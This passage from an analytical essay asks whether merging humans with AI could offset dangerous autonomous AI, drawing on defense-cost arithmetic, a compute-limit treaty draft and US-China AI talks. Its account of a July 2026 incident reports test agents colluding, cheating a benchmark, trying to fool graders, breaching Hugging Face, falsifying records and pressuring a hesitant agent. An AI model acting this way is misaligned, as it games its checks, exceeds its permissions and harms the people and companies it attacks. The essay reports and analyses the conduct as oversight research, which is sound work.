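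Without a halt to AI development, a delay of a few years in the implants would greatly increase how much they must speed up alignment research to win the race. As an invented example, suppose alignment needs 30 years of research at today's pace, and somebody will build a dangerous AI in 10 years. If good implants arrive in 5 years, researchers will have 25 years of work left and 5 years to do it, so the implants must make them five times as productive. If the implants arrive in 8 years, they must make researchers 11 times as productive.

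The deadline could also be closer than 10 years. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their 3-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it does assume that a trend on eight small tasks carries over to research at big AI companies.

### Who gets the implants

The deadline also depends on who else has implants. If the people making AI more capable get them too, as niplav expects, the benefit for safety might be zero.

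In the example, suppose the implants arrive after 5 years and make everybody five times as productive, including the people building dangerous AI. Those builders had 5 years of work left, and now they finish it in 1. Alignment researchers also do 5 years' worth of work in that year, so the dangerous AI arrives with 10 of the necessary 30 years of alignment research complete, just as it would have without implants. For alignment research to finish in time, the implants would have to speed it up five times as much as they speed up AI development.

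Augmentation could favor alignment. Alignment is mainly short of ideas, while AI companies also need enormous amounts of computing power, so making researchers cleverer might speed up alignment more. I find this argument fairly persuasive, but it isn't decisive. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, choosing better experiments had the same effect as adding computing power, so augmented researchers could also get more out of the computers that AI companies already have.

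Greater intelligence might also change what people choose to work on. In response to the worry that implants wouldn't make anyone wiser, niplav considers the possibility that such wisdom isn't a separate trait. Perhaps AI researchers become concerned about the danger mainly because they happen to encounter the arguments and have time to think them through. If so, people who could take in more information faster might be more likely to stop building dangerous AI. But many of the people building AI today are highly intelligent and know the arguments well.

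The most direct way to favor alignment would be to control who gets the implants. niplav suggests that a company with a strong lead in the technology could supply it only to organizations working on alignment. Neuralink and Merge Labs, the obvious candidates, seem unlikely to do this. Musk, who controls Neuralink, also controls an AI developer, now called SpaceXAI, as The Economist notes. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. Both implant companies would also give up most of their customers.

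### Better decisions at the start

Even a short lead could be useful. Shulman hoped augmentation would lead to better decisions when the first AGIs appear. A lead of a few months might be enough for that if augmentation were widely used before AGI arrived, but he doubted it would be.

He was also skeptical about brain-computer interfaces. Giving an AI the ability to read from and write to human brains is a bad idea if people don't trust it. If they have a trustworthy, helpful AI, it will understand them very well through ordinary speech. He also thought it would be hard to enhance an adult much, because many differences in cognitive ability arise while the brain is developing.

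Anthropic has some evidence that people are still better than AI at judging proposals for alignment research. It comes from a benchmark called TASTE, which is separate from Jaffe and Sherburn's. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and a forum post about the work, *TASTE*, reports that the models did worse.

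This suggests that merged humans would have something to contribute. But a reply to a reader's question in the post's discussion confirms that the human researchers agreed more than chance only after discussing their judgments, which the models had no opportunity to do. The benchmark also rewards agreement with researchers, who could all be wrong about which projects will succeed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody is yet good at telling a real solution from an illusory one, agreeing with today's experts isn't the skill that augmented humans most need.

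### Genes and uploads

Implants may not be the best way to augment people, and other methods might produce much larger gains. They would probably also take longer.

Genetic enhancement of embryos has the most predictable delay. A child born in 2028 would be 25 in 2053, so Shulman thinks this route matters only if AI takes decades. Gene therapy for adults would be quicker if it worked. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thought that giving people the genes of natural short sleepers looked more achievable than raising their intelligence. Cutting someone's sleep from 8 hours to 4 would give them 25% more waking time. By the formula, that would keep them ahead of AI for only about 2 more months if AI doubles every 6 months.

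Whole-brain emulation has far more potential, because an upload could run faster than a brain and make copies of itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a team of uploads working at accelerated speed to make AGI safe. A team running 20 times as fast as biological researchers could do 30 years of thinking in 18 months. That would nearly solve the time problem if the work were mostly thinking, but the team would still have to wait for computers to train any large AI its experiments required.

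Enhancement could be promising, as Sotala and Yampolskiy think it is, even if AGIs eventually outperform uploads. The uploads would have to use their head start to produce safe AGI, after which they wouldn't need to stay ahead. niplav adds that implant research might bring emulation closer by improving scientists' understanding of the brain, but that emulations would help only if they advanced alignment more than AI capabilities.

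Emulation could also arrive too late because of the research that leads to it. Shulman warns that scientists might work out the algorithms that parts of the brain use before they could emulate a particular person. AI developers could then build those algorithms into an AGI, so work on uploads would have hastened the danger that uploads were meant to address.

Nobody knows how long serious augmentation would take or when humans would lose control of AI. *We have to Upgrade* guessed in 2023 that augmentation was about 15 years away and loss of control about 6. On those figures, humans would lose control around 2029 and serious augmentation would arrive around 2038, so a halt to AI development would have to last about nine years before augmented researchers could start work. Commenters were more pessimistic. One, who had left a neuroscience PhD because the field seemed too slow, put substantial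 enhancement 50 to 75 years away and thought it was easier to gain time by delaying AI than by speeding up enhancement.

Another commenter gave the 15-year estimate almost no chance. They thought it might take 30 years even with radical breakthroughs, which they expected mostly in worlds where superintelligence already existed and hadn't killed everyone. Shulman is more hopeful and suggests that people could use early AGI to develop emulation quickly. Both may be right that advanced AI is the fastest way to powerful augmentation. But people would then have to align that AI before they had the augmentation, with roughly the brains they have now.

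## The reply that many merged humans could hold a dangerous AI in check

Merged humans wouldn't need to stay ahead of autonomous AI if enough of them could stop it together. A town's police don't have to be cleverer than its cleverest burglar, because they outnumber the burglar and can call for help. On this view, an outside developer's dangerous AI would be one powerful actor among millions, and the others would contain it.

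Musk and Urban argued in Wait But Why's 2017 explainer that if everyone has extraordinary powers, no single actor can easily do mass harm, because equally capable people would resist any attempt. This argument expands on Musk's 2016 claim that widespread merging would solve the control problem.

The explainer's history of human cooperation strengthens the argument. Urban points out that Einstein couldn't have invented the bow and arrow if he had been raised alone in the woods, because it took many people building on one another's ideas. The number of possible conversation groups also grows from 26 among five people to 1,048,555 among twenty. If implants let people share ideas more easily, a dangerous AI might face something more like one enormous mind than a crowd. But AIs can share ideas too, as more than a thousand of them did in July 2026.

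### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes the argument more precise. It assumes that a group of humans of similar size to an unaligned AI could match any strategy the AI used to gain influence over the long-run future with an analogous one, and gain about as much. If this holds, and humans start with 99% of the world's resources while a misaligned AI starts with 1%, humans should keep about 99% of the influence. They can have equally capable AI working for them, so they don't have to outthink the misaligned AI themselves.

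The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they had gone second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

A conflict with an AI might not be symmetrical. If the AI's best strategy is a surprise attack that leaves nobody able to respond, the human equivalent is to attack first, but people can only do that if they know the AI exists and is dangerous.

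Wei Dai raised another problem in the comments on the post. People may be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will lose ground to one that doesn't have to. Christiano replied that users don't need to direct each step, because they could ask their AI to gain influence on their behalf and make sure they stay in control of it.

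Merged humans could presumably understand subtler strategies than other people. But Christiano's answer works by leaving most of the planning to the AI, and unmerged people could do that too. The more merged humans rely on that approach, the less their merging contributes to the result.

Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An outside developer with a popular product could go from 1% of the world's resources to 20% without attacking anybody. Wei Dai suggested that strategy-stealing is better described as a goal than as an assumption, since people would have to work to make it true.

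### Making defense easier

One way to help defenders is to improve their technology. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization or democracy. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with very little central power. Modern equivalents of those mountains include air filters, vaccines that anyone can make quickly, more secure computers, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.

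In his sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes the aim as keeping people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". That suits this problem because good defenses would work even against outside developers who had no interest in merging or cooperating with anyone.

Buterin also supports merging. He expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless a world government can stop every small group that tries, and he doubts that people operating tools by hand could compete with it. So he accepts the objection's premise that outside developers will exist, and sees brain-computer interfaces as part of the answer.

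Buterin is less confident that a balance of power would last. The largest program's share of Ethereum's network fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because the community made a deliberate effort to stop any one program from running more than half of it. He thinks a balance between independent superintelligent AIs would be even less stable, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, and nothing could then restore the balance.

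### What defense costs

Merged humans can hold a dangerous AI in check only if they control most of the relevant resources, notice the threat in time and act together. Defense also can't require too many more resources than attack. The limit depends on how large the attacker is.

Suppose that stopping each unit of attack takes *k* units of defense. (In the last section *k* was the gain from augmentation; here it is a cost.) If the attacker has a share *a* of all resources, the defenders have 1 − *a*, and they need *k* × *a* to stop everything the attacker can do. They hold out as long as *k* × *a* is no more than 1 − *a*, which means that *a* can be at most

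1 / (1 + *k*).

| Units of defense per unit of attack (*k*) | Largest attacker that defenders can stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% of resources |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The defenders hardly need to be a majority when defense requires few resources, but when it requires a hundred times as much as attack, they lose to anyone with more than about 1% of the world's resources.

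The relevant resource might be computing power rather than people. An outside developer could employ a tiny fraction of humanity and still run 10% of the world's AI chips. If *k* is 10 and chips are the relevant resource, that developer could beat everyone else combined, even if they had all merged. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and a large country's military would have plenty of resources.

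The formula also overstates the defenders' strength because it assumes they put all their resources into defense. If they put in 5% and *k* is 10, the largest attacker they can stop has a share of about 0.5% instead of 9%. They could put in more during an emergency, but only if they noticed it early enough. If only a quarter of them joined in, the limit would be 2.4% even if that quarter used everything they had.

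Warning also matters because it can tell defenders which target to protect. Suppose that defending a target takes the same resources as attacking it, but the attacker can choose any of 100 targets. Defenders who know which one is next only have to protect that one, so *k* is 1. Without that knowledge they have to protect all of them, so *k* is 100 and the limit falls from 50% to 1%.

Merging could help by making defenders more productive. Doubling their productivity has the same effect as halving *k*, and at *k* = 10 it raises the limit from 9% to 17%. This makes Buterin's proposal look better than merging where *k* is high. Technology that cut *k* from 100 to 1 would help as much as making every defender a hundred times as productive, and defenders could use it without implants, though merged researchers might invent it.

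The attacker may grow too. Suppose an AI starts with 0.1% of resources, and its resources double relative to everyone else's every six months. It would pass the limit after about 40 months at *k* = 10, and after about 20 months at *k* = 100.

### Software fixes and pandemics

Software can take little work to defend. A company can write one fix for a flaw and send it to every customer. If the fix takes 100 hours of work and prevents attacks that would have taken 1,000 hours, *k* is 0.1. This only works if the company finds the flaw before attackers do and customers install the fix.

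An engineered pandemic is much harder to defend against, because a disease copies itself while masks, filters and vaccines have to reach people one at a time. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $10 million and making the world's buildings safe from airborne disease costs $100 billion. Then *k* would be 10,000, and the defenders could stop only an attacker with less than about 0.01% of all resources.

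That comparison slightly understates the value of filters, because they would also work against the next airborne disease. If they prevented a hundred attacks, *k* would fall to 100. But people would have to pay for the filters before the first attack, probably without knowing whether anyone was planning one.

Buterin's essays describe what such a defense might look like. In *My techno-optimism*, he wants detection systems and vaccine production fast enough to make a vaccine widely available within a month of a pandemic's start. In *d/acc*, he imagines an outbreak in 2042. Filters already make it harder for the disease to spread, and 60% of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they are infected. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out.

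If that 60% infected nobody and everyone else behaved as usual, each case would infect roughly 40% as many people as before. The outbreak would shrink only if the filters had already reduced infections per case to below 2.5. For a disease in which each case would otherwise infect 10 people, the filters would need to prevent roughly three-quarters of infections.

A disease could also spread widely in the month before a vaccine arrived. If an attacker infected 1,000 people in different cities and the number doubled every three days, about a million people would have the disease by the end of the month. Merged scientists might shorten the wait by designing a vaccine faster, but somebody would still have to manufacture and deliver it.

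Strategy-stealing would also fail if an unmerged AI used disease as a weapon, because merged humans have bodies that can be infected and the AI doesn't. Their nearest equivalent would be to cut off the AI's electricity or destroy its computers, but merged humans would rely on electricity and computers too.

### If no defense works

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from 2019, addresses the worst case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there might be a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials. Most people would never have used one, but a few would have, and no city could have protected itself.

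In the formula, a black ball is a technology for which *k* is enormous, so having a majority barely helps the defenders. Merging everyone wouldn't change that, and it could be a disaster if some merged humans didn't stay well-intentioned. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, five billion merged adults would include 5,000 people who wanted to.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. He doesn't claim to have shown that any possible technology would have this effect. But anyone who relies on merged humans as a defense is betting that none would, or that nobody will develop one before defenses improve.

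The policing could be extreme. *d/acc* quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that whoever is at the center of such a system may be the source of the danger. He would rather build defenses good enough to make such surveillance unnecessary. But the criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling was that there may not be time to build them. People could build good defenses in fifty years, but some critics expected AGI in three years and superintelligence three years after that.

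### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence about two of the reply's requirements, detecting a threat and acting together. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately. Many had impossible tasks, and on July 8 one of them left a request for help on an internal service they used to install software. Others found it and replied. Within about five days, roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

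The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answer to any task by cheating. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got it, so they started several large projects to fool it. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. By July 12 they had spread through much of the company's infrastructure.

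This is evidence against treating a dangerous AI as one actor among millions. The attackers were copies of two models, and they formed a team of hundreds within hours. Some coordinated while others specialized. METR found that agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own scores, because the results would help the group. Over 90% of the agents on the message board at the time joined the attack.

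Merged humans would have to organize as quickly as the AI, even though they would have separate jobs, employers and interests, and might be asleep when it acted. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company responded, among other changes, by making sure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents weren't perfectly organized either, but they still broke in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

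### How the defenders did

Hugging Face handled the attack fairly well. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that looks for unusual activity helped discover the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. By July 13, about two days after the attackers first got in, it had shut them out.

It also had some luck. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. So by the time Hugging Face shut the attackers out, the attack was much weaker than on July 11.

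Safeguards on commercial AI models also slowed the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Defenders may be unable to use AI when they need it, even if they have most of the world's AI.

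An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand its significance. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on July 19, 68 days after the first message.

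OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging for defenders in general, but it is a weak argument for merging, because better detection only required the company to turn on software it already had, which people can do without an implant.

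The agents were also easier to catch than an AI that was trying to escape human attention would be. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In early July their activity was heavy enough to crash the service they were using for messages. They did learn to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but the ones it noticed were small and obvious tests.

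The incident also shows the limits of fixing flaws one at a time. In June, agents had gained administrator access to the internal service. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and by July 13 they had administrator access again through a different flaw. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its own systems, but only after the attackers had used them. A persistent attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and thousands of agents can search for one at once.

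### Who polices the police

If attackers are this fast, defenders will need AI to do much of the policing. Goertzel and Pitt proposed that AGIs police one another, but this works only if most of them are safe, which is why Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about flaws the AGIs might share.

The size of the problem depends on how similar the police are to one another. Suppose five AIs watch for an attack and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they all miss the same attacks, the chance is 10%, the same as with one AI.

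The July incident suggests that AI police might not be very independent. The transcripts were far too long for METR's investigators to read, so they had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

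Agents can also recruit one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission and continued. Some other agents left because they thought the attack was unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This limited mutual policing didn't stop the attack, and none of the refusals that OpenAI describes involved warning a person.

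According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

Merged humans meet the requirement for safe police much better, at least if they stay well-intentioned and in charge of their AI. They would also bring different experiences and suspicions, so they would be less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake. This seems to be the strongest reason to think that merging itself, and not just having good AI, would help defenders.

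Merged humans keep this advantage only while their human part does some of the policing. A merged human who checks every suspicious event will be too slow to stop an attack that involves thousands of actions. One who relies on the AI component to flag suspicious events will miss whatever it fails to detect, and millions of these components may come from the same two or three companies and miss the same things. A reasonable compromise would be for AI to raise the alarm and merged humans to investigate. People without implants already work this way, so merging would help only to the extent that it made people better investigators.

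Merged humans would also need access to the AI they were meant to check. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI invited them in and gave them the transcripts. An outside developer could refuse. Unless merged humans had a legal right to inspect its AI, they would then have to detect it from the damage it did elsewhere, as Hugging Face did.

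### From computers to bodies

The Hugging Face attack is evidence about computer security, but a poor guide to how well people would defend against a biological or military attack. Computers are in some ways unusually easy to defend. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials, rebuild damaged machines and study a record of what the attackers had done. After a biological attack, there would be no comparable way to undo infections and deaths, and the disease might spread for weeks before anyone realized it was an attack. Buterin notes that people might never find out who made an artificial plague.

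In other ways, computers are unusually easy to attack. The agents could try thousands of actions and learn from the failures almost immediately, without needing anything from the physical world. To make a weapon, an AI would probably need materials, equipment and either human helpers or robots. Experiments would take longer and suppliers might become suspicious, which would give defenders more chances to intervene. An AI would therefore probably move more slowly outside computer networks than the agents did in the July attack.

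Defenders have more opportunities before a biological attack than they would against a hacker, but far fewer good options once the disease is spreading. Merged humans would therefore do the most good by catching the attacker while it was still ordering supplies, though there might be very little to see at that stage.

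## The reply that augmented humans could govern AI development

The best time to stop a dangerous AI is before anyone builds it. Augmented humans might do this by negotiating, monitoring and enforcing limits on unmerged AI better than people can today. If the limits held, outside developers could no longer build such systems, so premise 3 of the objection would be false.

Governing AI development would take less augmentation than staying ahead of AI, since the augmented humans would only have to outthink the people who build it. They would presumably be better at forecasting danger, designing inspections and drafting agreements, which are mostly intellectual work. But outthinking people doesn't make them obey, and other parts of governance depend on a government's consent, the public accepting the rules as legitimate, the right to enter a building in another country, or the force to shut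 it down. The reply works only if the intellectual work is what currently limits governance.

### How a limit would work

A draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, shows what a limit might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers could continue safely, which might take decades.

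They would prefer to restrict AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training. The draft therefore restricts the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted, training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and anything larger would be illegal.

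That limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments couldn't stop people from using many of these models, because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But the draft would forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

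To enforce this, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it had declared to the coalition. It would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared clusters using supply records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers.

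The 16-chip limit makes sense given the limits on training. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to perform 10^24. A cheat who stayed below the chip limit could train faster only by linking several small clusters, which the draft also prohibits.

Under the draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would be on site when a developer wanted to train a medium-sized system, and either side could refuse to allow the training. The inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable without extra computation. Governments would enforce this ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

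After a breach, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. Chips kept in known places would be easier to disable, and the risk of losing them should deter some cheating.

The draft does not distinguish between merged and unmerged AI. An agent that ran on an existing model and made decisions without a human would stay legal. The AI part of a merged human would be illegal if training it took too much computation.

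It may also have come too late to work as written. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training won't be enough once somebody has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could do a substantial part of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people use AI, which would be more invasive. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments suggest that AI already does some AI research well.

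### What critics object to

Buterin's main objection to Bostrom's surveillance scenario, that whoever runs the system may be the source of the danger, also applies to this treaty. Two governments would have a veto over everyone else's AI and would track the people able to build it. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is coming soon, but otherwise governments would be concentrating power to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

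Scher and colleagues think the defenses that Buterin prefers are worth having but insufficient, partly because attackers may get a new capability before defenders have prepared for it. For example, AI might be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them all.

A critic could also say that the treaty is too weak. Because it keeps the chips, a country that withdrew could quickly start a huge training run in its own data centers. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on other countries to act in time. Inspectors would warn them, but at least one of those countries would still have to use or threaten force.

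### Where better thinking would help

Better forecasting could greatly reduce what governments give up by signing a treaty. The limit on training is low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. If augmented researchers could tell in advance which systems were harmless, the treaty could permit those systems.

Engineers could also make inspections less intrusive. Inspectors need physical access because today's chips can't reliably report what they are doing. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, which would allow fewer inspections. A merged engineer who perfected these mechanisms a few years sooner would help governance, especially if a government didn't want foreign inspectors in its data centers.

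Drafting a treaty seems a smaller obstacle, since four people have already written one with definitions, thresholds and deadlines. Augmented lawyers might close some loopholes.

However, merged humans would make awkward inspectors. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or electronic storage devices out of a training facility. A merged inspector would keep part of their memory in a computer, so they would have to disconnect before entering. Even then, Chinese officials might not want to admit someone with an American company's implant, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese one.

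Merging could also make banned research harder to police, because the treaty relies on AI expertise being rare and enhancement would give it to many more people. If 20,000 people had the skills for such research, 100 inspectors could interview all of them once a year by seeing 200 people each. If implants raised the number of capable people to a million, the same schedule would take 5,000 inspectors.

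A clever negotiator may find terms that both sides prefer to no deal, but can't accept them on a president's behalf. A government might also hesitate to sign an agreement proposed by people it knew to be much cleverer than its own officials, in case they had hidden an advantage in it.

### What depends on consent

The recent history of AI law suggests that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack ideas for how to do it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a California bill that addressed catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Donald Trump later revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was much narrower than the bill.

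Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm might be irreversible. They also find that existing regulations don't address that risk, so if their legal argument is correct, states are neglecting their duty. Augmented lawyers might argue the case better, but a state can lose the argument and still refuse to act.

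Scher and colleagues largely accept Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning that one state's refusal could defeat a ban. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing limits elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else with security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions. These measures depend on power that the two governments already have without implants.

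Such pressure has not fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four exceptions in half a century is a respectable record, but with superintelligence even one might be too many.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

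At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they did not agree to limit AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

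The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council confirming an "AI Dialogue". The disagreement is trivial, but a treaty on training would need both countries to agree on much harder definitions.

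Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week, and that Bessent wanted American labs to keep their lead, which he considered the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

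None of the announced measures limits training or lets either country inspect the other's chips. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Augmented advisers might have helped a little. If fear of cheating keeps the two countries from agreeing, a better way to verify compliance could remove that fear. But better verification would not persuade a government that would rather win than have both sides stop. Trump objected to global rules in general, and Bessent wants to stay ahead.

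### A ban on unmerged AI alone

Advocates of merging might prefer a treaty that banned unmerged AI and allowed merged systems of any size. Businesses would give up less than under a general halt, and every powerful AI would have a person in it. But defining what counts as having a person in an AI would be difficult.

Suppose a company gives one employee an implant and has them approve everything its AI does. The employee thinks "yes" several times a minute, all day. In practice the AI is autonomous, because it does everything except give the approval, but the company could claim that this is a merged system.

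The Shenzhen agreement has the same gap. As Bessent put it, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer could meet that requirement by pressing a button to approve a plan that one AI had written using intelligence that another had selected. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the rule will work. Armed forces have reasons to interpret it loosely. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the US Congress told the military in 2000 to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and that a US Air Force report saw cutting manpower as the best way to save money.

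Inspectors could first check whether a person has time to review the AI's decisions. Reading a 500-word summary takes about two minutes, so a person can read 30 in an hour. If the AI makes 3,000 important decisions in that hour and each has its own summary, the person can read only about 1% of them. This check would catch the most obvious failures of oversight, but a company could bundle a hundred decisions into each summary, and merged people might absorb information faster.

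A stricter rule could require the human to do a minimum share of the work. If that share were 1%, by Amdahl's law no merged system could be more than 100 times as fast as a person. Inspectors could compare a company's output with the hours its merged employees had worked. But the reward for cheating would rise as machines got faster. With machines 100 times as fast as people, a company that secretly removed the human from the work would double its speed. With machines 1,000 times as fast, its speed would increase about 11-fold.

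Inspectors could also plant mistakes, slipping 20 bad decisions into the queue and requiring the person to reject at least 10. Someone who normally catches 80% of such mistakes would almost always pass, and someone who catches 10% would almost never pass. This would work well for an ordinary employee who clicks "yes" on a screen. In a merged system, though, the AI half might notice the mistakes and prompt the person to reject them. If the two think as one agent, it's unclear how an inspector could tell which half had noticed.

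The most direct test is to run the system without the person and see whether its decisions change. This would create an unmerged AI, which the treaty bans, so the test would have to be supervised. It could also fail people who were doing their job. Someone who overrules the AI once in a thousand decisions might be preventing a disaster, but a trial of 100 decisions would show no difference about 90% of the time. As the AI improved, conscientious merged humans would have less reason to overrule it, so they would be harder to distinguish from people who approved everything.

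Implants that record brain activity might provide a new kind of evidence by showing whether a person was paying attention when they approved something, which a mouse click can't show. But the person could pay attention without understanding what they approved, or might have understood only the information the AI selected for them. Checking this evidence would also give inspectors access to recordings of employees' brain activity.

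Together, these tests could probably expose a company that employed one inattentive person to approve its AI's decisions. They would work much less well against a company that employed fifty attentive approvers but let its AI choose what they saw. A limit on training doesn't need such tests, because it restricts the AI before anyone merges with it. If merged systems were exempt, inspectors would have to judge whether a human mind was really in control instead of counting chips.

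### Why enforcement gets harder

Counting chips also works less well over time, because developers need fewer of them to build the same system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead.

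Suppose that training a certain dangerous system costs $1 billion, and that the cost falls threefold each year. After about 4.2 years (log(100)/log(3)), training it would cost $10 million, which thousands of organizations could afford.

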